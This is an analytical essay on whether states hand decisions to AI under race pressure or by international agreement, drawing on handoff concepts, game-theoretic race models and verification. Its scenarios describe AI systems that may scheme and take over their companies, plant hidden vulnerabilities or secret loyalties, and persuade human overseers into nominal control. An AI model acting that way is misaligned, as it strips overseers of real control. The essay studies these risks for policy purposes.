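# Handing decisions to AI by international agreement or under the pressure of a race

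## What is handed to AI, and the two ways states could do it

The entry *Handoff* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate takes place, defines an AI handoff as a group of humans granting AIs a position of trust, decision-making power, or both. Its standard example is a leading AI company that lets its own systems choose research priorities, decide how to build and release their successors, and manage relations with governments and competitors. A state could do the same with military planning, intelligence analysis, diplomacy or AI research. It could act alone because it fears that a rival will delegate first, or it could agree with that rival on the pace and terms. This raises the questions of whether the two routes lead to different outcomes and whether states could manage the agreed one.

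Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the goals its developers intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and researchers call it scheming when the system also hides this from the people who test it. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, needed to train and run AI systems. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. I. J. Good coined the phrase, and *Is This the Singularity?* recounts his view that a superhuman machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. A first-mover advantage is what a state gains by delegating before its rival does, such as quicker decisions in a crisis or a research lead that compounds.

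### Trust and decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project writes detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might arrive, distinguished two kinds of handoff in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (March 2026). Trust handoff means putting AI systems in a position where they could seize control if they chose to, and relying on them not to. Decision handoff means letting AI systems make decisions in practice, even if a human still formally approves them. Both can happen on a small or large scale.

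A programmer who lets Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, write most of a program has made a small trust handoff. The tool could plant security holes that the programmer would never notice, and the programmer trusts it not to. Kokotajlo takes his example of a large handoff from *AI 2027*, a scenario by his group. By September 2027 in the scenario, thousands of copies of a system named Agent-4 run across an AI company's data centres. Agent-4 is better than people at all programming and hacking, helps to secure the network it runs on, advises the company's leaders, and is designing its own successor. It appears loyal, but if it isn't, Agent-4 and its descendants gain control of the company, and quite plausibly of the world.

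The small example of handing over decisions again comes from programming. Kokotajlo describes giving up choices such as file structure, stating only a high-level goal, and pressing a key to accept each suggestion unless a two-second look shows that it is absurd. The large example is set in July 2028, in a branch of the same scenario. An American superintelligence negotiates and implements a complex treaty with its Chinese counterpart. The American system obeys a human Oversight Committee, but the committee doesn't object to the treaty. Each time it objected in the past, the system patiently explained why the members were wrong, and they ended up agreeing.

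Kokotajlo compares such an arrangement to a child king who trusts a Grand Vizier to run the kingdom. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to know whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. As a rough test, then, a decision has passed to AI when an outsider would predict it best by asking what the AI favours.

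Decision handoff is a matter of degree, so a human veto can still matter. At one extreme, an autonomous drone fights with no human involved during combat. Further along, AI systems need approval from people who hold strong views, think hard, and block whatever looks bad to them. If human involvement increases far enough, the humans are making the decisions themselves. Knowing that a veto exists is therefore of little use without knowing how often its holders use it and on what grounds. Even a record of use is ambiguous, because a committee that never objects may have stopped thinking or may be dealing with a system that is right every time. A committee much less capable than the system has no easy way to tell which.

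If a human signs off on decisions but in practice accepts whatever the AI recommends, human control is nominal. This can happen without anyone intending it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that current AI agents (systems that carry out many-step tasks on their own) offer almost none of the mechanisms an overseer would need. Kopalnia Wiedzy's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?*, a Polish press summary of their paper, describes how control is lost. The overseer has to reconstruct a process that the machine ran. When the steps arrive faster than anyone can read them, the overseer takes smooth language as a sign that the work is correct and the presence of sources as a sign that it is reliable. Later requests for approval get less attention than early ones.

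That position paper is about commercial software. Generals are a different group, and they have less time. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's word for AI), Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council warns that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure without clear limits on which decisions stay with humans. In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that it leaves open how much participation is enough.

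A commenter on Kokotajlo's draft saw another gap, in which a president makes every decision personally but bases each one on briefings and analyses by Agent-4. The commenter proposed calling this "epistemic handoff" and thought it came close to decision handoff in disguise. It is hard for an agreement between states to cover, because there is no moment of approval to regulate. For example, a treaty could require a human to decide whether to launch a strike without restricting the AI system that warned of an incoming one.

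### Too early, too late, or too vague to say

Kokotajlo finds it hard to imagine a large decision handoff without a trust handoff. That would require AIs to make all the important decisions under controls so good that they could not take over if they tried. It is easy to imagine the reverse, where people entrust a system with dangerous power but still make the big decisions themselves. They may be right to keep those decisions, because honesty and obedience are not enough to qualify a system to make them. He compares this to a nonprofit board choosing a chief executive. A candidate may be entirely trustworthy, never lying to the board and always following its orders, and still have values or an appetite for risk that would lead the organisation in a direction the board does not want.

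The AI Futures Project expects, though it isn't confident, that most powerful actors will hand off trust too early and decisions too late. They will trust AI systems too early by, for example, automating AI research and bringing AI into the military while the evidence is still consistent with the systems scheming. They will hand off decisions too late by keeping a human in the loop long after the human mostly slows things down. There might be a "worst of both worlds" period in between, when AI systems could take over but aren't yet allowed to solve the problems they would solve better than people. The group adds that such a period would be reasonable if a system were trustworthy but had the wrong values.

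*distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of technical notes that accompany the project's later scenario, makes a related guess about AI companies. It predicts that they will probably never decide to hand off. Instead, they will scale up their systems past the relevant thresholds until humans are too slow to follow events, at which point the handoff will have happened. These forecasts come from people who know the industry, but they aren't based on data about governments. If something similar held for states, though, the actual transfer of authority could already have happened by the date a treaty set for the formal one.

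The LessWrong user Onni objected that both concepts are vague and "unfalsifiable". Kokotajlo hopes that AIs watching one another might make trust handoff unnecessary, yet his list of trust handoffs includes a system of diverse AIs that monitor each other and could do harm only by colluding. People don't normally say that shareholders have handed off trust to a company's employees, even though the employees could together destroy the company. Without a line between handoff and its absence, no one can say that a forecast of trust handoff in a given year was wrong, and Onni doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt like one. Onni preferred to ask how much oversight there is, how well people have designed the checks and balances, and how far power is concentrated in one AI rather than spread among many competing ones. A member of the project replied that the concepts were hard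 to measure but not unfalsifiable, liked the comparison with human society, and asked for alternatives.

The objection seems right about dates, but it weakens the distinction itself less. Whether a system could take over and whether it makes the decisions are separate questions, even if both are matters of degree. Given the objection, an agreement should avoid the word "trust" and name things an inspector could look for, such as which systems have which permissions and who can revoke them.

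### Alone or by agreement

In race-driven delegation, a state acting on its own hands decisions to AI, mainly because it fears falling behind a rival. A ministry that automates its payroll to save money is also delegating, but it doesn't fit this definition because its motive is different. The pressure to delegate also comes from the technology itself. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt and Stastny expect that as systems improve, it will become steadily less competitive and less feasible to avoid deferring to them on more and more decisions. Liao told VOA that China's army has already sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries.

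In a coordinated handoff, two or more states agree on the pace and terms of transferring decisions to AI. The states don't have to share an AI system. Each could hand decisions to its own AIs under common rules, which could begin with a long period in which neither hands over anything important. The reasoning is the same as for arms control. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal, in these terms: joint regulation lets both countries take the time they need to become confident in their systems without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

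A state might also refuse to hand off at all, by either route, and by late 2026 people were arguing loudly about whether it should. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs once they are aligned and well tested, because they could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and quick enough for a period of very rapid change. It also argues that representative democracy is already a kind of handoff. But voters can dismiss their representatives on a known date, so the comparison holds only to the extent that people could take power back from AIs. Opponents call the position "handoverism". Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports with dismay that many people in San Francisco see rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, rejected a "handover" of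 society, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has also disavowed the idea, though Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks his writings support it. The disavowals don't offer an alternative. *Being Against Handoverism* identifies only one plan that avoids handover and is not at least as bad, which is to refrain from building superintelligent AI, and that would presumably also require rivals to agree.

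### What an agreement could fix

The handoff terms are the conditions on which decisions pass to AI. A state acting alone sets its own, and can loosen them whenever the rival seems to be gaining. An agreement could fix six:

- Scope, meaning which decisions go to AI and which stay with people. It need not be all or nothing. Redwood Research describes deferring fully on some tasks while keeping control of others, and expects this well before full deference.
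- The systems that may receive them, including how capable they may be. Redwood's advice is to defer to AIs only a little above the minimum ability the job requires, since weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee.
- The tests a system must pass first. Bentham's Bulldog asks for strong evidence against scheming, either from good behaviour in important situations where the AI could have misbehaved or from research that reads its motives from its internals. The AI should also have a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, and there should be a period in which people make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with it.
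- The veto: who holds it, how long they have, and what they must do before they approve. One remedy that Kopalnia Wiedzy reports from Mitchell and her colleagues is to make the approver state the reasons and assumptions behind an approval before giving it.
- The pace at which the scope may widen, and whether one side may move before the other is ready.
- The way back, meaning who can order the return of a decision to humans, and what has to stay in working order so that they can take it.

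The terms conflict with each other. A veto that takes a day is useless in a missile exchange that takes half an hour, and if the pace is quick enough, the people holding the veto will stop reading the decisions they could veto. LessWrong also lists transparency, meaning who knows that a handoff has happened and how far it goes. Between rivals, every other term depends on transparency, because neither side can hold the other to a limit it can't check.

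### Handback

Handback is the return of decisions from AI systems to humans. People might want it because the systems are doing badly, or because the emergency that justified the handoff is over. The systems might also propose it if they cannot show that they would stay reliable at the next level of capability. Handback only works if somebody is able to take the decisions back.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automated systems erodes the critical skills that oversight requires. This matters in rare, hard cases, when someone who has had little reason to practise must act as an expert. There is reason to expect a worse problem in governments, because officials learn to judge difficult plans by making them. If AI takes over the planning, the next generation of officials will have reviewed many plans without ever making one, though their reviews may still sound competent for years.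 The better the systems perform, the more wasteful it will seem to have staff keep practising without them.

Nobody has observed a government that has handed its decisions to AI, so it is unknown how quickly its staff would lose the skill to make them. A fairly clear remedy is for staff to practice regularly without AI and to have enough time and authority to challenge its recommendations. A state in a race has a reason to skip this, because exercises cost money and slow its staff down while its rival's staff speeds up. An agreement could require both states to accept the expense and delay.

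### How to compare the routes

Five outcomes matter for the comparison. Loss of control to misaligned AI is the one most writers on handoff fear most. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He regards the risk as exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. This is one expert's judgement, and it concerns speed, so it favours an agreement only to the extent that the agreement slows AI development.

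War could follow from a machine's error or from a state's fear that its rival is about to pull ahead. Liao expects AI mistakes to kill people repeatedly until a catastrophe forces a rethink, but he also told VOA that concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war are still lacking.

Concentration of power is a separate danger, because even a perfectly aligned system may be aligned to very few people. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* lists ways a leading AI company might stop its competitors, including taking over the world by mass persuasion or with its own army, and planting secret loyalties in rivals' systems. An international agreement doesn't remove this danger by itself, since two governments that together control all advanced AI would also hold concentrated power.

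Caution delays benefits, from medicine to the prevention of other disasters. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the deal postpones superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and anyone who thinks AI would make better decisions than people must count those ten years as a loss.

Finally, reversibility affects how much weight each of the other considerations should get. Most losses from delay can be recovered later, though not by the people who die waiting for a cure. A takeover by a misaligned system probably could not be undone, and a small group whose AIs run the army and the police might be almost as hard to remove.

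## What game theory says about delegating early and agreeing to wait

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Modellers can use it to test the argument, usually made without mathematics, that rivalry will push states into handing decisions to AI before they believe it is safe. Game theory can't supply the facts that the models need, such as how large the risk is or how much a state gains by going first, and most of the disagreement among modellers is about these facts.

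### The argument that rivalry forces delegation

Stanisław Lem gave an early version of the argument in his 1959 novel *The Investigation*. One of its characters reasons that weapons will stop improving once both superpowers have nuclear missiles and a button to launch them, leaving only the brains in command to improve. Human brains can't improve much, so both sides automate their headquarters. A machine that looks ten moves ahead beats one that looks eight or nine, so each side builds a bigger one and feeds it more information about society. Soon the machine asks for money. If parliament debates the request, the other side may get ahead, so parliament loses its say. The character advises the two sides to reach an agreement, whatever they must give up.

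The argument behind the fiction has four steps. Machines decide faster than people do. As more of a process runs at machine speed, the human who has to approve its output becomes the slowest part. Once a rival removes its own approvers, a delay that used to matter little can mean losing a battle or a research lead. Removing approvers is also hard to undo, because the people who used to decide retire or lose practice while the organisation is rebuilt around the faster system.

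An essay in War Room (2026), published by the US Army War College, predicts that commanders who are the bottleneck will bundle decisions together, defer too readily to AI recommendations, or change the system's settings without permission. At best, according to the essay, they will keep up an illusion of human control while the machines have actual control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the pressure from rivals. It argues that a state relying on humans for defence, economic development or regulation may be at a significant disadvantage against a state willing to give AI systems more power. It describes first-mover advantages as particularly strong in military applications, economic planning and diplomatic strategy. Expecting automation also hastens it, because firms and workers stop investing in skills they expect machines to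 take over, which leaves less human skill to fall back on. Neither the pressure from rivals nor the loss of skills depends on an AI seeking power.

On this account, restraint by a few countries doesn't help much. If some of them give up the economic benefits of AI to keep humans in charge, the most powerful economies may end up in the states whose people have the least say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that rules such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions will depend on international coordination, and even then they expect such rules to serve mostly as stopgaps. They also give two reasons to delegate that would remain even if rivals agreed to wait. AI administrators are cheap and tireless, and if a government can control them, they don't build up independent power or refuse orders on principle, as officials sometimes do.

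This argument rests on incentives and on analogies, such as oil states that pay little attention to citizens they don't need to tax. It is more convincing for some decisions than for others. A person who must approve each shot of a missile-defence battery is plainly a bottleneck, but a minister who takes a week over a trade agreement probably isn't, since the other government has to consider it too. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for assuming that technological progress will continue without interruption. The claim that delegation is hard to undo is also open to doubt. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* says the AI systems themselves are likely enough to hand decisions back that people shouldn't dismantle their own decision-making institutions in the meantime.

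A more basic reply is that a state that delegates hastily may harm mainly itself. An army that hands targeting to an untested system may hit its own troops, and a government whose AI plans the economy badly may cause a recession at home. A sensible rival would then wait, watch and copy whatever works. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) partly supports this reply. It argues that a state that loses control of a system strong enough to defeat a superpower has created a threat to its own existence, and that even a controllable system would give the few people running it the means for a coup at home. These arguments show that the racing state is also in danger, but not that its rival is safe.

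### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up and don't come from any published model. Two states each choose whether to wait or to delegate early. If both wait, they stay at parity, which is worth 50 to each. If only one delegates early, it gets 90 and the other gets 10. Each early delegation also adds an independent chance p of a disaster that leaves both with 0.

Suppose p is 0.2. A state that delegates alone then expects 0.8 × 90 = 72, and its rival expects 0.8 × 10 = 8. If both delegate, neither has an advantage, but both systems have to avoid disaster, so each state expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 50 = 32. In the table, the state's own payoff comes first and its rival's second.

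| | Rival waits | Rival delegates early |
|---|---|---|
| State waits | 50, 50 | 8, 72 |
| State delegates early | 72, 8 | 32, 32 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A state earns more by delegating whether its rival waits (72 rather than 50) or delegates (32 rather than 8). Both states therefore delegate and end up with 32 each, when they could have had 50 each by waiting. This can happen even if neither is reckless or mistaken about the danger. Mutual delegation is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only its own.

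The game changes as the risk p rises. Delegating alone beats parity only if 90(1 − p) is more than 50, which means p is below 4/9, or about 44%. If the rival delegates, delegating too is better than waiting as long as 50(1 − p)² is more than 10(1 − p), which means p is below 0.8. Between 4/9 and 0.8, the game is a stag hunt, also known as a trust dilemma. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Each state wants to wait if the other waits and to delegate if the other delegates, so mutual waiting and mutual delegation are both equilibria. Above 0.8, waiting is best whatever the rival does.

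In a stag hunt, the more dangerous both states think early delegation is, the less they need to trust each other. When p is 0.45, just inside the range, a state should wait only if it is at least 95% sure that its rival will. At 0.5 it needs to be 60% sure, and at 0.6 only 22%.

To fit the self-harm reply into the same example, suppose that a failed delegation leaves only the delegator with 0 and gives a rival that hasn't failed 90. Delegating alone is still the better choice while p is below 4/9, so the risk of harming itself doesn't deter a state that thinks p is small. But following a rival's lead is now better only up to a p of about 0.38, instead of 0.8. The threshold falls because a state that waits can now profit from its rival's mistakes, whereas in a shared disaster it would suffer from them anyway and so have less to lose by delegating too. A good part of the pressure to follow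 therefore depends on the disaster being shared.

### Repeating the game

States choose more than once. Suppose they agree to wait and then play the game again every period with p = 0.2, where a disaster makes both lose only that period's value. If one cheats, the other finds out after k periods (the detection lag), and both delegate from then on. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values next period's payoff compared with this period's.

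Keeping the agreement is worth 50 a period. A cheater gets 72 a period until discovery and 32 afterwards. If discovery takes k periods, the cheater's average, weighted by δ, is 72(1 − δ^k) + 32δ^k, or 72 − 40δ^k. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if δ^k ≥ 0.55. With δ at 0.9, the agreement holds if cheating is discovered within 5 periods, and with δ at 0.8, within 2. If δ is below 0.55, cheating is better even if it is discovered after one period.

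The value of δ depends on both patience and the chance that there will be a next period that matters. If an intelligence explosion had a 30% chance of settling the contest in any given period, δ couldn't exceed 0.7, and the tolerable lag would fall to a single period. Inspection therefore has to be fast relative to AI progress, and a system that was good enough for missiles could be much too slow.

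The threat of punishment behind the agreement also has a weakness. After a breach, both states would do better by going back to waiting (50 each) than by carrying out the punishment (32 each), so a state that expects quick forgiveness is less deterred from cheating.

The calculation also assumes that the cheated state can restore parity by delegating too. If the cheater's lead is permanent and leaves it with 50 or more a period even after discovery, the cheater comes out ahead however short the lag is, so detecting a breach afterward would not deter it. The parties to an agreement would have to detect preparations for a breach, or stop a lead from compounding before it became permanent.

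The condition stays the same if each state's delegation carries a single 20% risk of permanent ruin, rather than of one lost period, which may seem too mild for the loss of control over AI. It changes if the risk of permanent ruin recurs in every period that a state delegates. Waiting then beats cheating whenever δ is above about 0.69, even if nobody ever detects the cheating. So patient states would need little policing if they believed that the danger accumulates, but a lot if they believed that a system is safe once it has survived its first year.

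### How much the first move is worth

A smaller first-mover advantage can remove the dilemma. If a lone delegator in the example gets 60 instead of 90, and its rival gets 40 instead of 10, a state gains by delegating alone only if p is below one in six. At a p of 0.2, its expected payoff is 48, which is less than parity, so no agreement is needed. If the payoffs are 75 and 25, the limit rises to one in three, and at the same p the states are back in the prisoner's dilemma.

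*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts a similar variable into a model that later researchers have built on. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, everyone suffers a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

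If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s times e, where s is the safety level and e is the enmity. The cut also adds risk if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n with n teams. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), capped at 1. For two teams with μ = 1, full enmity gives a safety level of one half, and therefore an even chance of disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk. A larger μ also helps, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

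*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when pausing the development of superintelligence would be in the interest of each of two states. A state that races and wins accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on surveys of researchers. A state that pauses accepts none but is slower. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control, C, is a multiple of the value of a safe win. It can exceed 1, so a catastrophe can outweigh the gain from winning, which the earlier model didn't allow.

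The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give two thresholds for C when two states are equally capable, W is 1 and there is little uncertainty about the technology. Each state does best to pause if the other pauses once C reaches about 1.6, and even if the other races once C reaches about 8.9. Below 1.6, both race although they know it may ruin them. Between the thresholds the game is a stag hunt, in which each state does best to match the other. If W is 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small window in which to overtake. Nobody knows C to within a factor of five, so we can't use the model to tell which of these situations the United States and China are in.

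Moving first can also be worth a lot when a small lead is enough to win, a property that *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) calls decisiveness. The highest score always wins in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but luck plays a part in this one, and a weaker state often wins when decisiveness is low. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety greatly raises the chance of winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues find this pattern in early nuclear research, where physicists still published openly while estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Roussel and colleagues agree that uncertainty favours restraint. In their formulas, doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2.

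These models all let the modeller set the prize and the danger separately. Katzke and Futerman argue that with superintelligence, the conditions that create the prize also increase the danger. The first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage only if the AI's capability grew very quickly and undermined nuclear deterrence. Such rapid growth would also make the AI hardest to control, and a rival who saw it coming would have reason to attack the data centres beforehand. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which draws on their paper, adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

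If that is right, a payoff of 90 against 10 would never come with a p as low as 0.2, and the game would be a stag hunt or safer. This seems to be the best argument against treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, but it applies to superintelligence, and much of what states might delegate is more modest. Handing logistics or intelligence analysis to AI could bring a moderate lead at a moderate risk, and there the prisoner's dilemma still applies.

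### What each side believes and knows

States act on their own estimates of the risk, which may differ. Suppose that in the worked example one state puts p at 0.2 and the other at 0.6. The optimistic state delegates whatever its rival does. The cautious state would wait if its rival did, but its best response here is to delegate too, because it would wait alone only if it put p above 0.8. One optimist is therefore enough to produce mutual delegation, which both states like less than mutual waiting. Evidence that both governments accept about the danger could matter as much as promises, because without it one side may not want the agreement at all.

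Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about trust. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the state it deceives gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too, so they conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough. But this conclusion depends on numbers chosen to illustrate a trust dilemma. The worked example at a p of 0.5 is also a trust dilemma, and there a state should hold back only if it thinks the chance is above 60%.

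They also describe a case in which racing is the better choice. The United States is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the United States regards those two outcomes as equally bad, it faces a 10% risk by building and a 20% risk by waiting, so it builds. It would wait instead if it became confident that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%, even if the technology stayed the same.

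According to Roussel and colleagues, states are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. Their evidence includes open letters by researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 Bletchley summit on AI safety and the government institutes that followed it. This is fairly weak evidence about C, because a government can fund a safety institute and still think that losing the race would be worse. Their preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Those affiliations don't affect the mathematics, but the claim that a moratorium is closer than people assume depends on how one reads the polls and summits.

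In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas imply when μ is 1.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
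| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team may cut corners to catch up if it knows it is weak, or to stay ahead if it knows its rival is close behind. A team that knows neither side's position has neither motive, but no real government is that ignorant, so it is more useful to compare states that know only their own position with states that also know their rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this openness can work in either direction. States may learn that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut corners, or learn that they are close and drop their precautions. The first effect is stronger except when decisiveness is high, so openness usually makes the race safer.

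Close rivals in an agreement each need to see whether the other is keeping to the handoff terms, but an inspector who can see that may also learn how good the other side's systems are. In a close and highly decisive race, knowing that makes cutting corners more tempting. Ideally, inspections would show whether each side is complying without revealing how capable its systems are.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states that learn as they go. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. In their model, making the powerful version safer can raise the overall risk. If both states were holding back because it was too dangerous, they may start using it after a modest improvement. Economists call this risk compensation. It suggests a problem for an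 agreement that requires only tests, since a government may be tempted to delegate to a system that has become safer but is still not safe. Limiting the scope of the delegation would help to contain the effect.

The two models disagree about close races. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a decisive race is most dangerous when the two states know they are level. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, if enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard avoids the risky technology until it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it takes the risk of using the technology while it is behind, and the shared risk falls once it draws level. The models probably differ because a state that has drawn level in *Safety Not Guaranteed* can wait and expect to learn more next period, while states in the other model choose only once. It is therefore unclear whether slowing the leader would make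 a race between the United States and China safer.

A gap between the leader and the laggard can also give them something to trade. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can be self-enforcing, because each side does better by keeping it. But when the rewards of being first are high, the deal prevents a race only if the gap is medium-sized. A similar agreement on handing decisions to AI might offer civilian AI to a state that keeps its military decisions under human control.

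### More than two players

Most of these results assume two states. Roussel and colleagues defend the assumption on the grounds that few countries have the computing infrastructure and talent, but they expect that additional players would shrink the range in which a moratorium is rational. In the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five at full enmity raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 80% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that didn't need to skimp on safety.

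Trust also becomes harder to sustain with more rivals. Suppose that a state will wait only if it is at least 60% sure that every rival is waiting, as in the two-player example at a p of 0.5. A single rival then has to be 60% likely to wait, while four rivals who decide independently each have to be 88% likely to wait. A deal between Washington and Beijing could still work if nobody else was close enough to matter, but it would become fragile as capable systems spread.

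The players inside each state may matter more than additional states. Game theorists usually treat a state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues list this among the limits of their model, noting that an American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a short-term gain to the country's long-term interest. The problem is worse for delegation, because a ministry can slide into nominal human control without any minister having chosen to delegate, whereas nobody builds a superintelligence by accident. The commanders in the War Room essay who change settings without permission would be breaching an agreement that their government was trying to keep. The agreement wouldn't last long if the other side responded to every such breach by permanently delegating everything, as in the repeated game. But if it overlooked these breaches, a government could cheat deliberately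 and blame a lapse in discipline.

### From building AI to delegating to it

The published models above are about building a dangerous technology first. Delegation differs in two ways that partly offset each other. First, a state can delegate in small steps. This doesn't remove the temptation to cheat, since the gain and the risk of each step may shrink together, but it limits what a cheater can win before the other side finds out. Second, delegation brings benefits along the way, such as cheaper administration or quicker planning, so a state that waits gives something up every year. According to Roussel and colleagues, a 2026 RAND model includes such benefits when comparing strategies for the race to artificial general intelligence.

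In most of the models, the race ends when somebody wins. But a state that delegates second still runs its army on its own AI, and a mistake by that system can start a war as easily as a mistake by the leader's. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that states take less care in a version of their model where the loser's precautions also affect the risk of disaster. Each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with a rival. This suggests that the basic models understate the danger of mutual delegation.

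Secrecy is probably the largest difference. Katzke and Futerman think a ban on superintelligence projects could work because such a project would need enormous data centres and would be easy to distinguish from ordinary civilian AI. They expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because its military and civilian uses are nearly indistinguishable and it will be widespread in both. A decision handoff is much more like AI in general. The same model, on the same servers, can advise a general who weighs its advice or one who always accepts it, and satellite images wouldn't show which. If cheating takes a long time to detect, each state in the repeated game at a p of 0.2 has a reason to cheat and to assume that the other already has.

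## Whether AI systems could make the agreement after the handoff

Some people think governments could hand decisions to AI separately, without agreeing first, and the systems in charge would then reach the agreement that the humans could not. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems make a treaty in this way.

Supporters of this view expect AI systems to negotiate better than diplomats and to build better technology for coordination. They also expect AIs to be easier to trust than human leaders, whose intentions nobody can inspect, because one AI might inspect another's code. An AI might also be able to bind itself to an agreement. Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives enforcing agreements as one reason to hand off trust. The United States and China might want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, to avoid being stuck in an arms race in robots, weapons of mass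 destruction and mass persuasion. Neither can count on the other's future leaders to keep that promise, but both might count on AIs trained to keep it, if the AIs are probably aligned.

If this is right, handoff could slow AI progress. People usually expect the opposite, since a government would hand off mainly because events were moving too fast for humans. According to an argument from 2026, aligned AIs would recognise that rapid progress could cause human extinction. They might manage to slow it within a couple of weeks, where human leaders with the same fear had failed, because AIs negotiate better and can inspect each other. Even misaligned AIs would have a reason to slow down, since their successors might not share their goals, but they would probably need to improve quickly to disempower humans before anyone caught them. The same author adds that progress might instead become much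 faster.

The idea that AI systems could make the agreement after the handoff is a guess about systems nobody has built. It is most plausible if both sides have handed decisions to AI. If only one side has, its AI can't inspect the rival government's intentions, and that government's promises are no more binding than before. The AI would then be in much the same race as the humans it replaced.

### Programs that read each other

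Game theorists have a precise version of the claim about inspectable code. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other's text and then picks an action. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player can do better by submitting a different one.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the worked example, with p at 0.2, each state gets 50 if both wait and 32 if both delegate early. If only one delegates early, it gets 72 and the other gets 8. Suppose each state submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, wait. Otherwise, delegate early."

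1. Each program compares the two texts, finds a match and waits. Both states get 50.
2. If one state switches to a program that always delegates, the other program finds a mismatch and delegates too. Both get 32, so the switch costs the cheater 18.
3. If the state switches to any other program, however clever, there is still a mismatch and its rival still delegates. The most it can get is 32.

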